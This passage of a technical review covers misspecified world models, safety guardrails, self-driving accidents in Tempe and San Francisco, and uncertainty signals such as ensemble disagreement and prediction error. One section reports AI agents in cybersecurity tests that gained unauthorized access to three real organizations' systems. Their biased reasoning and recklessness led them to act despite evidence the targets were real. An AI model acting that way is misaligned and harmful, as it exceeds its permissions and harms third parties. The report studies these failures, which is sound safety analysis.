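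A tiny initial belief in the truth causes the opposite problem. If that belief is one in a million, α must be below 5 × 10⁻⁸, so the guardrail has to account for very far-fetched dangers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated game with ten possible actions, 1,024 hypotheses and at most 25 turns. A reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. Across 10,000 games per setting, a guardrail with a very small α prevented almost all explosions but rejected nearly every action. With α close to 1, it usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as a guardrail that simply averaged over the hypotheses. The true hypothesis was always among the 1,024, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when it is missing.

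A later proposal has a similar limit. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe an AI system that would predict the consequences of actions without having goals of its own. They measure harm by what a Bayesian agent with the same data and initial beliefs would expect, rather than by what is true. They acknowledge that these expectations can be wrong under misspecification, and their safety argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power. It addresses deception and hidden goals, so it offers little protection if both the predictor and the ideal Bayesian agent are wrong about the floor.

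### Alternatives to assuming the truth is on the list

The most direct remedy is to give the robot more hypotheses. If it considers every possible fall rate, 1,000 crossings are enough to estimate the rate at 3%, give or take half a percentage point. But this solves only the problem the robot's designers noticed, and the robot still assumes the same rate at every speed and on every floor. Jewson notes that misspecification can't be ruled out even in some very complex models, which are also harder to interpret and need more computation.

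Adding hypotheses can make the problem worse. When Grünwald and van Ommen allowed models with up to 100 variables instead of 50, standard Bayesian learning took longer to recover, even though both lists included the best hypothesis. A longer list also gives each hypothesis a smaller share of the initial belief, which makes the harm bound more cautious. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, much as people without a complete theory of the world can still imagine what could go wrong. They list this as an open problem.

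*Imprecise probability* allows hypotheses to be partial. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, called a *credal set*, with no specification of which one applies. The robot might consider three ranges for the fall rate: below 2%, between 2% and 5%, and above 5%. After 1,000 crossings with 30 falls, only the middle range remains plausible. The worst rate in that range is 5%, which makes the short route worth −0.5 points, so the robot takes the detour. It doesn't need a separate hypothesis for a rate of exactly 3%, and the rate could even vary from day to day within the range. Realizability now requires only that the truth stay inside one of the sets, which is much easier to satisfy.

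*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) develops guarantees for this kind of learning. In this paper, a hypothesis can predict the results of one recommended action and make no prediction about any other. The guarantees limit how much the agent loses while it learns, but don't address whether a computer could run the procedure fast enough. An earlier paper on simple repeated choices, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), also leaves efficient algorithms as an open question.

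*Infra-Bayesianism* extends this approach to agents that make a series of decisions. It distinguishes uncertainty that an agent can reasonably express as probabilities from *Knightian* uncertainty, for which it has no basis for choosing any. The agent averages over the first kind and assumes the worst about the second. In Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, the agent values a plan with return f at

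min over (λ, μ, b) of λ·E_μ[f] + b

Here μ is a probability distribution over what might happen, λ is its weight, and b is a fixed amount. Without b, an agent that assumes the worst can make a plan and later reject it, even if nothing unexpected has happened. When an observation rules out some events, an ordinary Bayesian agent ignores them from then on, but the infra-Bayesian agent adds the value it would have obtained in them to b, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan. If every set contains just one distribution, the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian learning.

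Aryal and colleagues report that their agent had lower worst-case regret than standard agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which the reward depends on an earlier prediction of the agent's choice. They consider this relevant to real situations, such as when drivers anticipate how a self-driving car will behave. But their program handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state, so it couldn't yet plan a robot's route along a corridor, where each movement changes the robot's position.

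Planning for the worst case can also make the robot too cautious. If it uses a single range from 1% to 10%, the short route is worth −11 points in the worst case, so the robot always takes the detour, even if the true rate is 1% and the short route would earn 2.9 points more each time. Narrower ranges reduce this loss but are more likely to exclude the true rate. The worst case also covers only dangers that the designers included in at least one set. If the sets describe falls but not collisions with a nurse, even the most cautious robot will ignore the risk of hitting one.

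## Accidents in which a system misjudged its situation

Software that controls real machines can also leave out a situation that the machine later encounters. In 2018, a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The car's software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere except at a crosswalk.

A gap like this rarely causes an accident on its own. A system can misidentify what is in front of it (perception), expect the wrong thing to happen next (prediction), respond badly to what it expects (planning), or operate where nobody catches its mistakes (set-up). Investigators often can't separate these causes using the accident record alone, because it shows only what happened, not what would have happened under other conditions. They can learn more by rerunning the events with the conditions changed, which was possible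 in two of the four cases below.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a test car was driving itself at about 45 mph on a dry, lit road. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's own data, so its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes in unusual detail what the software computed.

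The software first classified each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the typical goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. It normally predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow the lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it assumed the object would stay where it was. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, it might still predict from her movement that she would cross.

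It never classified the woman as a pedestrian at all. Each time it changed her class, it also discarded her earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
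| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software always predicted that the woman would stay out of the car's way. Two positions recorded a second apart would have shown that she was walking toward the car's lane, but the software rarely kept a history that long. Even when it had a few tenths of a second of history, it predicted that she would follow the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. At 1.5 seconds, it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking toward.

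Perception and prediction both failed here. The software's summary of the past left out the pedestrian's movement, and jaywalking was not on its list of possible goals. More trips along the route could not have added that goal, because the software had no way to represent it. Uber's staff knew that people might jaywalk, since the company trained its operators to expect it and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

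The software made its one correct prediction 1.2 seconds before impact, when it recognized that a collision was imminent, but its planning rules kept it from braking hard. Because of concerns about false alarms, Uber had designed it to hold back braking for one second in such an emergency and leave the operator to take over. It gave her no alert during that second. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision entirely within its braking limits. It couldn't, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

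The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres away when the software recognized the emergency. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Brakes need a moment to reach full force, so immediate full braking might not have prevented the collision, but it would have made the impact much slower.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. Volvo's system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognized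 the emergency, so much of the difference came from how each system responded to a late warning.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down toward it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also cited Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, and it had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. Other contributing factors were the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

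The predictions were undoubtedly wrong, but it is less clear how much they contributed to the crash. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018. This version recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking early enough to prevent the crash. But Uber had changed several parts of the software by then. It could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere, kept an object's history when its class changed, and no longer held back braking. The simulation can't show which of these changes was decisive.

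The path predictor that the NTSB describes relied on predefined classes and goals. The crash is strong evidence that leaving a possibility out of a system's model can be deadly, but weak evidence about neural networks that learn their own latent state and dynamics. A learned model could also discard information about a pedestrian's movement, but this crash doesn't show how often that happens.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

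On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. According to IoT World Today's *Cruise Recalls, Updates Its Self-Driving Cars After Accident*, the Cruise car dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) and left her trapped and seriously injured.

According to Cruise's recall filing, the software chose what to do after a collision based on who was involved, where the impact occurred (at the front or the side, for example) and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. If the car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path, the software could wrongly choose to pull over. In San Francisco, it reportedly mistook a frontal collision for a side impact.

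Pulling over can make sense after a minor scrape, because a stopped car blocks traffic. But the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, warned that moving after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. Suppose we count blocking the lane as 1 point of harm and dragging a person as 1,000. The car should then stay put whenever the chance that someone is underneath is above 0.1%. A program that acts only on the most likely type of collision would ignore a chance that small and pull over.

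The main error was in perception, and a planning rule turned it into further harm. A rule that assigns a response to each type of collision is closer to a policy than to a world model, because the car can follow it without predicting what the response will do to the person underneath. The accident is therefore weak evidence about learned world models, even though the car clearly misjudged its situation.

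The official files also give limited support for a more precise attribution. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* names the collision detection subsystem as the component involved but lists the cause only as "NR" (not reported). NHTSA's investigation file quotes Cruise's description of the defect, so the file isn't independent confirmation. Krisher (2023) writes in an Associated Press report on the recall of all 950 cars that the updated cars will remain stationary in similar cases. The cars still have to recognize such cases to do that.

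### A wrong prediction about vehicles that bend

Six months before the San Francisco accident, Cruise issued a recall that concerned prediction more directly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* describes a risk that the software "could inaccurately predict the movement of articulated vehicles", which have sections joined by a hinge, such as a bus that bends in the middle.

If the software modelled such a bus as one rigid body, the model was misspecified and could predict the front correctly while misplacing the rear by metres. Alternatively, the software might have been able to represent the hinge but had too few examples to learn from. The form again gives "NR" for the cause, and also for the component, so it does not favour either explanation or establish that the predictor was learned.

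The recall followed a collision, and Cruise reported no others from the same problem. It had updated all the affected cars by 25 March 2023, more than a week before it filed the recall. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise listed 300 units and estimated that all of them had the defect. Cars that run the same software are likely to misjudge a bus in the same way, whereas one human driver's error reveals little about other drivers. A single collision can therefore reveal a fault in the whole fleet, which the company can fix with a software update.

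This file is more relevant to world models than the one on the October accident because it identifies a wrong prediction as the hazard, but it still provides little evidence about why learned predictions fail.

### AI agents that took real systems for part of a test

Language-model agents can also misjudge their situation. On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during security tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

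*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents mostly to the models' false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a problem with the models' own tendencies.

In September, Anthropic revised that explanation after finding two further problems. One was *biased reasoning*, in which a model disregarded or misread evidence that its surroundings were real. The other was *recklessness*, a willingness to cause harm to complete a task. The company acknowledged that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong, because it had relied only on what they stated. It also reported a fourth incident, from January.

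The revision is based largely on experiments in which researchers returned a model to an earlier point in its recorded run, changed the evidence and let it continue. If a false belief alone caused the harm, correcting the belief should have prevented it. The results differed between models.

| Model | What it stated about its targets | What reduced harmful behaviour in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | An unambiguous statement that the target was real, or a recent reminder of which systems were in scope |
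| Internal research model | They were simulated, until it recognized a real company | Starting its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | They were real but part of the exercise | Signs that it had no permission |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | Not tested |

Mythos 5 provides the clearest evidence against the original explanation. Early in its run, it reasoned that its planned action would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. When researchers showed the same computer outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, compared with only about 1% during the run. In reruns, adding evidence of reality just before a harmful decision made the model more likely to state that the target might be real, from about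 11% of reruns to 88%. It still took actions outside the test environment in roughly 45% of the reruns with added evidence, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement stopped it from taking the planned action, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

The internal model's stated belief about whether its environment was real had more influence on its actions. It tested whether the internet was real but wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed copy. When it later recognized a real company, it stopped its attack. This may have been luck, because in reruns from that point it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped when researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when the statement described a simulation. The model also always gave up within four steps of losing its original target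 if it had a way to end the task without penalty.

Opus 4.7 identified the company correctly but misjudged the task rules, assuming it was allowed to access the system. In follow-up questions, it said the company was real in 89% of its answers and that it was authorized to access the system in 75%. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of reruns in which it interacted with the system from 69% to 23%, and a firmer instruction reduced it to zero.

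Anthropic has studied the January incident less closely. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. After accidentally making its assigned target unreachable, it tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it running.

None of this establishes what the models believed. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that its answer would stay private (27% compared with 13%). Its activations showed possible signs that it registered the environment as real in 19% of the steps where it explicitly called the environment simulated. But the tools used to analyse activations can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the results as only weak evidence. The reruns also have limits, because they included the model's earlier behaviour, and in longer ones another model simulated the computer's responses.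 METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate.

These cases involve trained networks, so they are more relevant to learned models than the car accidents are. But they don't show that the networks had learned the wrong dynamics. Mythos 5 correctly predicted what its action would mean on the real internet. It erred by misjudging which situation it was in and by acting despite its doubt.

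The test set-up is the most certain cause of the incidents. Anthropic believes they would not have occurred if the test environments had been properly isolated. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise emphasizes that the incidents were not caused by a model deciding to break out. But the misconfiguration doesn't explain why models behave differently under the same conditions. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour on real systems could be better or worse.

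## Signals of unreliability from inside the model

Before the crash in Tempe, Uber's software kept changing its classification of the woman crossing the road, a sign that its predictions about her were unreliable. An agent can also compute signals of unreliability from a learned world model before it acts. These signals are useful only if they rise when the model's predictions are wrong, and recent studies reach different conclusions about how well they track errors.

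### Ensemble disagreement

The best-known signal comes from training several predictors and comparing their outputs. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the usual method, a *deep ensemble*, whose members share the same architecture and training data and differ only in their random seeds. The seed determines a network's initial parameters and the order in which it processes the data.

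Each member m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². For M members whose means average μ̄, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, splits the uncertainty into two parts:

aleatoric = (1/M) Σ σₘ²

epistemic = (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The first is the amount of chance that the members expect on average. The second is the ensemble disagreement.

Suppose five ensemble members predict the hospital robot's stopping distance. On a familiar dry floor they predict 0.39, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 metres, a standard deviation of less than a centimetre. On the shiny floor they predict 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.3 metres, a standard deviation of 30 centimetres. To set a threshold, engineers compute the disagreement on familiar crossings that they kept out of training, and choose a value that only 1% of those crossings exceed, perhaps 3 centimetres. The robot slows down whenever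 the disagreement is higher. This limits the rate of false alarms on familiar floors, but not the rate at which the robot misses real dangers.

The five members should disagree more on inputs far from the training data. They all have to fit the same dry crossings, but training doesn't determine what they predict for a floor unlike any in the recordings, so their random starting points can lead them to different predictions. With unlimited data they should all converge to one prediction, so disagreement suggests that data are missing.

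The reverse doesn't follow. If y is the true value, then

(1/M) Σ (μₘ − y)² = (μ̄ − y)² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The left-hand side is the members' average squared error. Disagreement is only the last term, and the error all members share is in the first. Five separately trained versions of the earlier model that couldn't represent water would all make the same 90-centimetre error on a wet floor, so their disagreement would be almost zero.

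Ensembles in latent world models often consist of several small predictors that all receive the latent state from one encoder. If that encoder gives a mopped floor and a polished floor the same latent state, every predictor receives the same input for both, so comparing their predictions cannot reveal that the difference was lost.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, question the standard interpretation of disagreement. They studied simplified networks that train only their last layer and have more than enough parameters to fit all their data. The variance among the members' predictions equals the average of (h(x) − h∞(x))², where h(x) is one network's prediction and h∞(x) is the prediction of an infinitely wide network trained on the same data. The variance therefore measures how much the prediction would change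 if the network were larger. Under special assumptions this is proportional to a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty, but in general it isn't. Five members can therefore agree on a wrong prediction because a much larger network would make the same mistake.

Actual world models are more complicated than these networks, and Dern and colleagues don't claim that ensembles are useless. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, ensembles consistently beat approximate Bayesian methods at recognizing unfamiliar inputs, although their advantage shrinks once engineers calibrate the individual members. The robot has good reason to slow down when the members disagree strongly, but much less reason to speed up when they mostly agree.

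### Three warnings from a single model

Training several large video models is expensive, so in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) look for signs of unreliability inside a single model. They use "hallucination" to mean a prediction that looks plausible but differs from what would really happen, and they suspect it occurs mainly where training data are sparse.

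To test this, the researchers assembled MMBench2, a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, mazes and arcade games. Each of its 65,600 recordings includes the actions and rewards, and the simulators remain available, so the researchers can check any prediction. The recorded behaviour ranges from expert play to random movement. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks and set aside the other ten for later. The model's design largely follows Dreamer 4, with an encoder, a transformer that predicts the next latent state, and a decoder.

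The model can go wrong in three ways:

- *Perceptual* hallucination happens before any prediction. Given a maze it has never seen, the model may place the player and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a different maze from its training data.
- In *action-marginalized* hallucination, the predicted future barely depends on the action. The researchers test for this by shuffling the actions among examples. If the prediction error hardly rises, the model was ignoring them.
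- In *scene-diverging* hallucination, the rollout contains an impossible event, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang propose one runtime signal with each of these in mind. None of them needs extra training or examples with known errors. The first is the *round-trip residual*. The model decodes its predicted latent state ẑ into an image and encodes that image again:

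uᵣ = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

If ẑ describes a scene of a familiar kind, it should survive the round trip almost unchanged.

The second signal, *flow instability*, uses the fact that the transformer, like Dreamer 4's, refines noise into a prediction. At each of K steps it has a current estimate x̂ₖ of the finished latent state. The signal is how far this estimate still moves late in the process:

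u_f = average of ‖x̂ₖ₊₁ − x̂ₖ‖ over the second half of the steps

The third signal is the *variance across seeds*. The model predicts the same moment N times, with the same past and action but different starting noise:

uₛ = (1/N) Σ ‖ẑᵢ − z̄‖²

where z̄ is the average prediction. This resembles ensemble disagreement, but all N predictions come from one network. Hansen and Wang treat it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is debatable. A model that has learned correctly that a puddle causes a slide half the time should also give different answers for different seeds.

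All three signals rise when a lot is moving, so the researchers divide each by m, the typical change in the latent state from one step to the next in that task.

### How well the warnings track errors

Hansen and Wang computed the signals for 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames from the 200 training tasks. They compared the signals with the accuracy of the generated video, measured as its gain over repeating the last real frame. The rank correlation was about −0.80 for all three signals, so higher values usually went with less accurate video.

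They also tested whether the signals could identify tasks where the model ignored actions and tasks where its rollouts were no better than the repeated frame. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a signal scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Signal | Ignored actions | Diverging scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
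| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variance across seeds | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Flow instability, not divided by motion | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Scene motion alone identifies diverging scenes about as well as the three signals do. This is probably because a scene counts as diverging when the model's forecast is worse than repeating the last frame. Repeating the last frame is very accurate when almost nothing moves, so the model's forecast can easily be worse in tasks with little motion. The signals are also high in those tasks, because the researchers divide them by the motion. The correlation of −0.80 also relies on the repeated-frame forecast, so the same effect may make it look stronger than it is. The signals have a clearer advantage over scene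 motion at detecting ignored actions.

The correlation also pools sequences from 200 very different tasks, so a signal could produce it largely by separating easy tasks from hard ones. The hospital robot does one task and has to detect which moments in it are dangerous, so the correlation within a task matters more.

### Repairing the model with 50 new recordings

The scaled round-trip residual averaged 3.9 on ten tasks kept out of training and 1.3 on ten familiar ones, which shows more directly that a signal rises outside the training data. Much of the failure on the unfamiliar tasks was perceptual. The researchers' own encoder and decoder could not reproduce the scenes well, but Wan 2.1's image compressor, trained on far more varied data, could.

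Hansen and Wang then used the residual to choose new data. The model simulated several 32-step action sequences, and the agent carried out the one with the highest predicted residual, replanning every 16 steps. The researchers collected 50 recordings per task, trained the model further on them, and then used it with a planner. For comparison, they did the same with equal numbers of recordings from other sources. The starting model had already received extra training in which every task counted equally, because the 20 longest tasks had supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 shortest only 0.7%.

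| Source of new recordings | Gain over repeated frame | Task score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| An agent that does nothing | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Highest round-trip residual | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All of these together | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

Using the residual thus produced data about 90% as useful as an expert's, without an expert. But each score is based on only three attempts per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

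Training on recordings of random actions greatly improved the predicted video but lowered the task score. This may be partly because the planner starts its search from a policy that imitates recorded actions, and random actions are poor examples to imitate. The result resembles objective mismatch, in which better predictions on average don't guarantee better decisions.

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue". Their repair shows that missing data caused much of the error in these tasks, but not that it is always the cause, because they tested no model that was unable to represent what it needed to predict. In their table, the number of training frames barely predicts failure. All the tasks were simulated, and the researchers leave open whether the results hold for larger models or for real robots with noisy sensors. Collecting data where the residual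 is highest could also require a hospital robot to drive into puddles deliberately.

### Locating the suspect part of a prediction

A robot can tell from a single score that something in a predicted scene is wrong, but not whether the problem is the floor or a picture on the wall. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) produces a score for each part of the image. It uses an existing, unmodified world model whose latent state is a grid of 196 patches.

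They trained a separate network on real transitions. In training, this network receives the current latent state and a copy of the true next state with random noise added, and learns the direction that would remove the noise. At runtime it receives the world model's prediction instead. For a prediction at distance r from the nearest state that could really come next, the length of the network's output s is approximately r/σ², where σ is a small noise level. Its output has three uses:

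- The squared length ‖s‖² of the whole output indicates whether the prediction is suspect.
- The length of the output for each patch indicates where the error is.
- Moving the prediction by σ²s should bring it closer to a possible state.

In two simple navigation environments, the AUROC for detecting bad predictions was 0.80 and 0.69. The average precision for locating bad patches was 0.71 and 0.87, compared with 0.50 for guessing. In long rollouts, the most suspicious fifth of the patches accounted for more than 80% of the total error. Correction reduced the error of a single prediction by only 6.4% in one environment and 3.0% in the other.

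MEND needs no examples of wrong predictions for training, although Alrasheed and colleagues scale its score using predictions known to be correct. *HaWMPO* trains its detector on generated clips compared with the recorded outcome of the same actions. It uses both successful and failed attempts, since a failed attempt doesn't imply a false prediction.

MEND's serious limitation is that its detector checks whether the predicted state could follow from the current one under *any* action. Giving it the chosen action did not improve detection. If the model predicts that the robot will stop short of the nurse when it will really slide into her, both outcomes are possible next states. MEND would therefore have little to detect in the kind of error that matters most on the wet floor.

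### Familiar but wrong rollouts

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested ensemble disagreement in recurrent state-space models, the design that DreamerV3 uses. Five networks each predicted the next latent state, and the spread among their predictions was the signal. They trained agents five times on each of four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a cheetah run, making a robot hop and making a walking robot run.

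For each run, the researchers started rollouts from the ten states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. Each rollout lasted 50 steps, and the trained policy chose each action based on the imagined state, as it does during Dreamer's training. An extra decoder translated the latent states into body positions. The researchers then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared its body positions with the decoded ones.

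The position error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starts, but disagreement did not grow with it. Disagreement stayed low and flat from the familiar starts, and from the unfamiliar ones it began high but soon fell to the same level. The model also systematically predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. Its reward predictions were accurate when it received a new observation before each one, so the overestimate arose in imagined rollouts, where it predicts without new observations.

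Berger and colleagues explain this with an *attractor*, a region toward which rollouts drift. Suppose the robot is sliding sideways on the wet floor, which its model has rarely encountered. The first predicted step is uncertain. The next few lead back to a latent state that represents driving straight down a dry corridor, because most of the training data looked like that. All five ensemble members have learned to predict well from that state, so they agree, but the robot isn't in it. Disagreement only measures uncertainty about the next step, so it can't reveal that an earlier step led to the wrong state.

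This also suggests why the rewards were too high. A trained agent tends to do well in familiar states, so a rollout that drifts toward them also drifts toward success. A planner would then prefer the slide because of the reward that follows an imagined recovery.

The evidence that disagreement is decoupled from error is stronger than the evidence for the attractor. The researchers inferred the attractor from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, and they describe these findings as observations rather than definitive results. They also chose starting states with extreme disagreement, which made some decline in disagreement likely, and a good policy would bring a real robot back from an odd posture too. Position error is also an imperfect measure, since a cheetah that runs half a stride out of step can have a large error and still run well, but that wouldn't explain the overestimated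 rewards.

An agent could record the highest disagreement in a rollout instead of using the latest value. This would preserve the warning in rollouts with unfamiliar starts, but it wouldn't help in those with familiar starts, where no warning appeared.

For comparison, Berger and colleagues examined an ensemble that predicts joint positions and speeds without a learned latent state. When it started from an unfamiliar state, its rollout became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high, so the error was at least visible. They suspect that the way latent models are trained causes the difference and that better uncertainty estimates alone won't fix it.

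### Why the two studies differ

| | Hansen and Wang | Berger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer that refines noise into a prediction | Recurrent state-space model |
| Signal | Three signals from one model, divided by motion | Disagreement among five predictors |
| Length | Sequences of 24 frames | Rollouts of 50 steps |
| Starting states | Unused recordings of the training tasks | States with the lowest and highest disagreement |
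| Actions | Taken from recordings | Chosen by the policy during the rollout |
| Measure of error | Accuracy of the video | Body position and reward |

Hansen and Wang compare sequences and find that those with higher signals tend to be worse. Berger and colleagues follow a rollout through time and find that the signal doesn't rise with the error. These findings are compatible, because a signal can rank tasks correctly and still fall as each individual rollout gets worse.

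The starting states and actions probably matter too. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured disagreement among five predictors built on one image encoder, over five steps of the cheetah task. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 in situations typical of a trained policy and 0.03 in situations produced by random behaviour. So the signal can fail even in a short rollout. But unfamiliar situations can't be the whole explanation either, since Berger and colleagues also saw errors grow unnoticed from familiar starts.

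The effect of architecture is harder to judge. Vakalis found that predictions also moved toward the training data in this non-recurrent design, but a prespecified test did not confirm an attractor. In two other designs, the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.78 in one and 0.42 in the other. Adding a measure of distance from the training data made the ranking slightly worse in both.

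Using a different signal may not help. A rollout that has drifted to an ordinary dry corridor should change little when decoded and re-encoded, settle quickly and look similar for every seed, so all three of Hansen and Wang's signals could be low. MEND would detect an impossible jump, but perhaps not a gradual drift in which every step is possible. This prediction is based on how the signals work, and neither study tested it.

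A decisive experiment would train both architectures on the same recordings of the same tasks and compute every signal at every step. Each model would run for at least 50 steps from the same starting states, chosen by their distance from the training data in the simulator rather than by any of the signals. Each rollout would be run once with recorded actions and once with the policy's actions, and the simulator would supply the true positions and rewards. If the warnings fail only in the recurrent model, the architecture is the likely cause. If they fail only when the policy chooses the actions, its reactions to imagined states are probably steering the rollout back toward states that resemble the training data. If they work for 24 steps and then weaken, an agent could still use them for short plans. If ensemble disagreement fails where the round-trip residual doesn't, engineers should change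 the signal before they redesign the model.

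## Comparing predictions with what then happens

An agent can check its model by predicting the next observation, acting, and measuring how far the actual observation differs from the prediction. If this difference, the *prediction error*, exceeds a threshold, the agent raises an alarm. Unlike ensemble disagreement, prediction error uses evidence from outside the model, so it can reveal a mistake that every ensemble member shares.

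In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast as the model expects. The difference between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new camera image rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, but the disagreement between ensemble members stayed below its alarm level until the car hit an obstacle.

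### What a change looks like in the error

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, kept DreamerV3's world model running after training. At each step, it predicted the next 16 observations, and 16 steps later the researchers computed the average difference:

eₜ = (1/16) Σᵢ |ôₜ₊ᵢ − oₜ₊ᵢ|

Here ô is a predicted observation, o is the real one, and i runs from 1 to 16.

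A simulated walking robot dropped to its knees when gravity was raised by 50%, and the prediction error rose with each later fall. In another test, a real 600-gram quadcopter was hit with a broomstick while flying around a square. The error peaked at the blow and returned to its earlier level once the quadcopter had steadied itself.

A third experiment shows that choosing a threshold is hard. A simulated arm picked up a ball and held it in place, and then the researchers tripled the gear ratio of its elbow to imitate a defect. The prediction error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. But it had already reached about 1.5 while the healthy arm was picking up the ball, so any threshold low enough to catch the defect would also have raised a false alarm during normal work. The error in the elbow's rotation speed was a much clearer sign of the defect.

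Domberg and Schildbach report that they could not distinguish some other changes from noise in the overall error. They present individual runs, without detection rates or comparisons with other methods, so their study shows that the signal exists but not how reliable it is.

### A threshold without tuning

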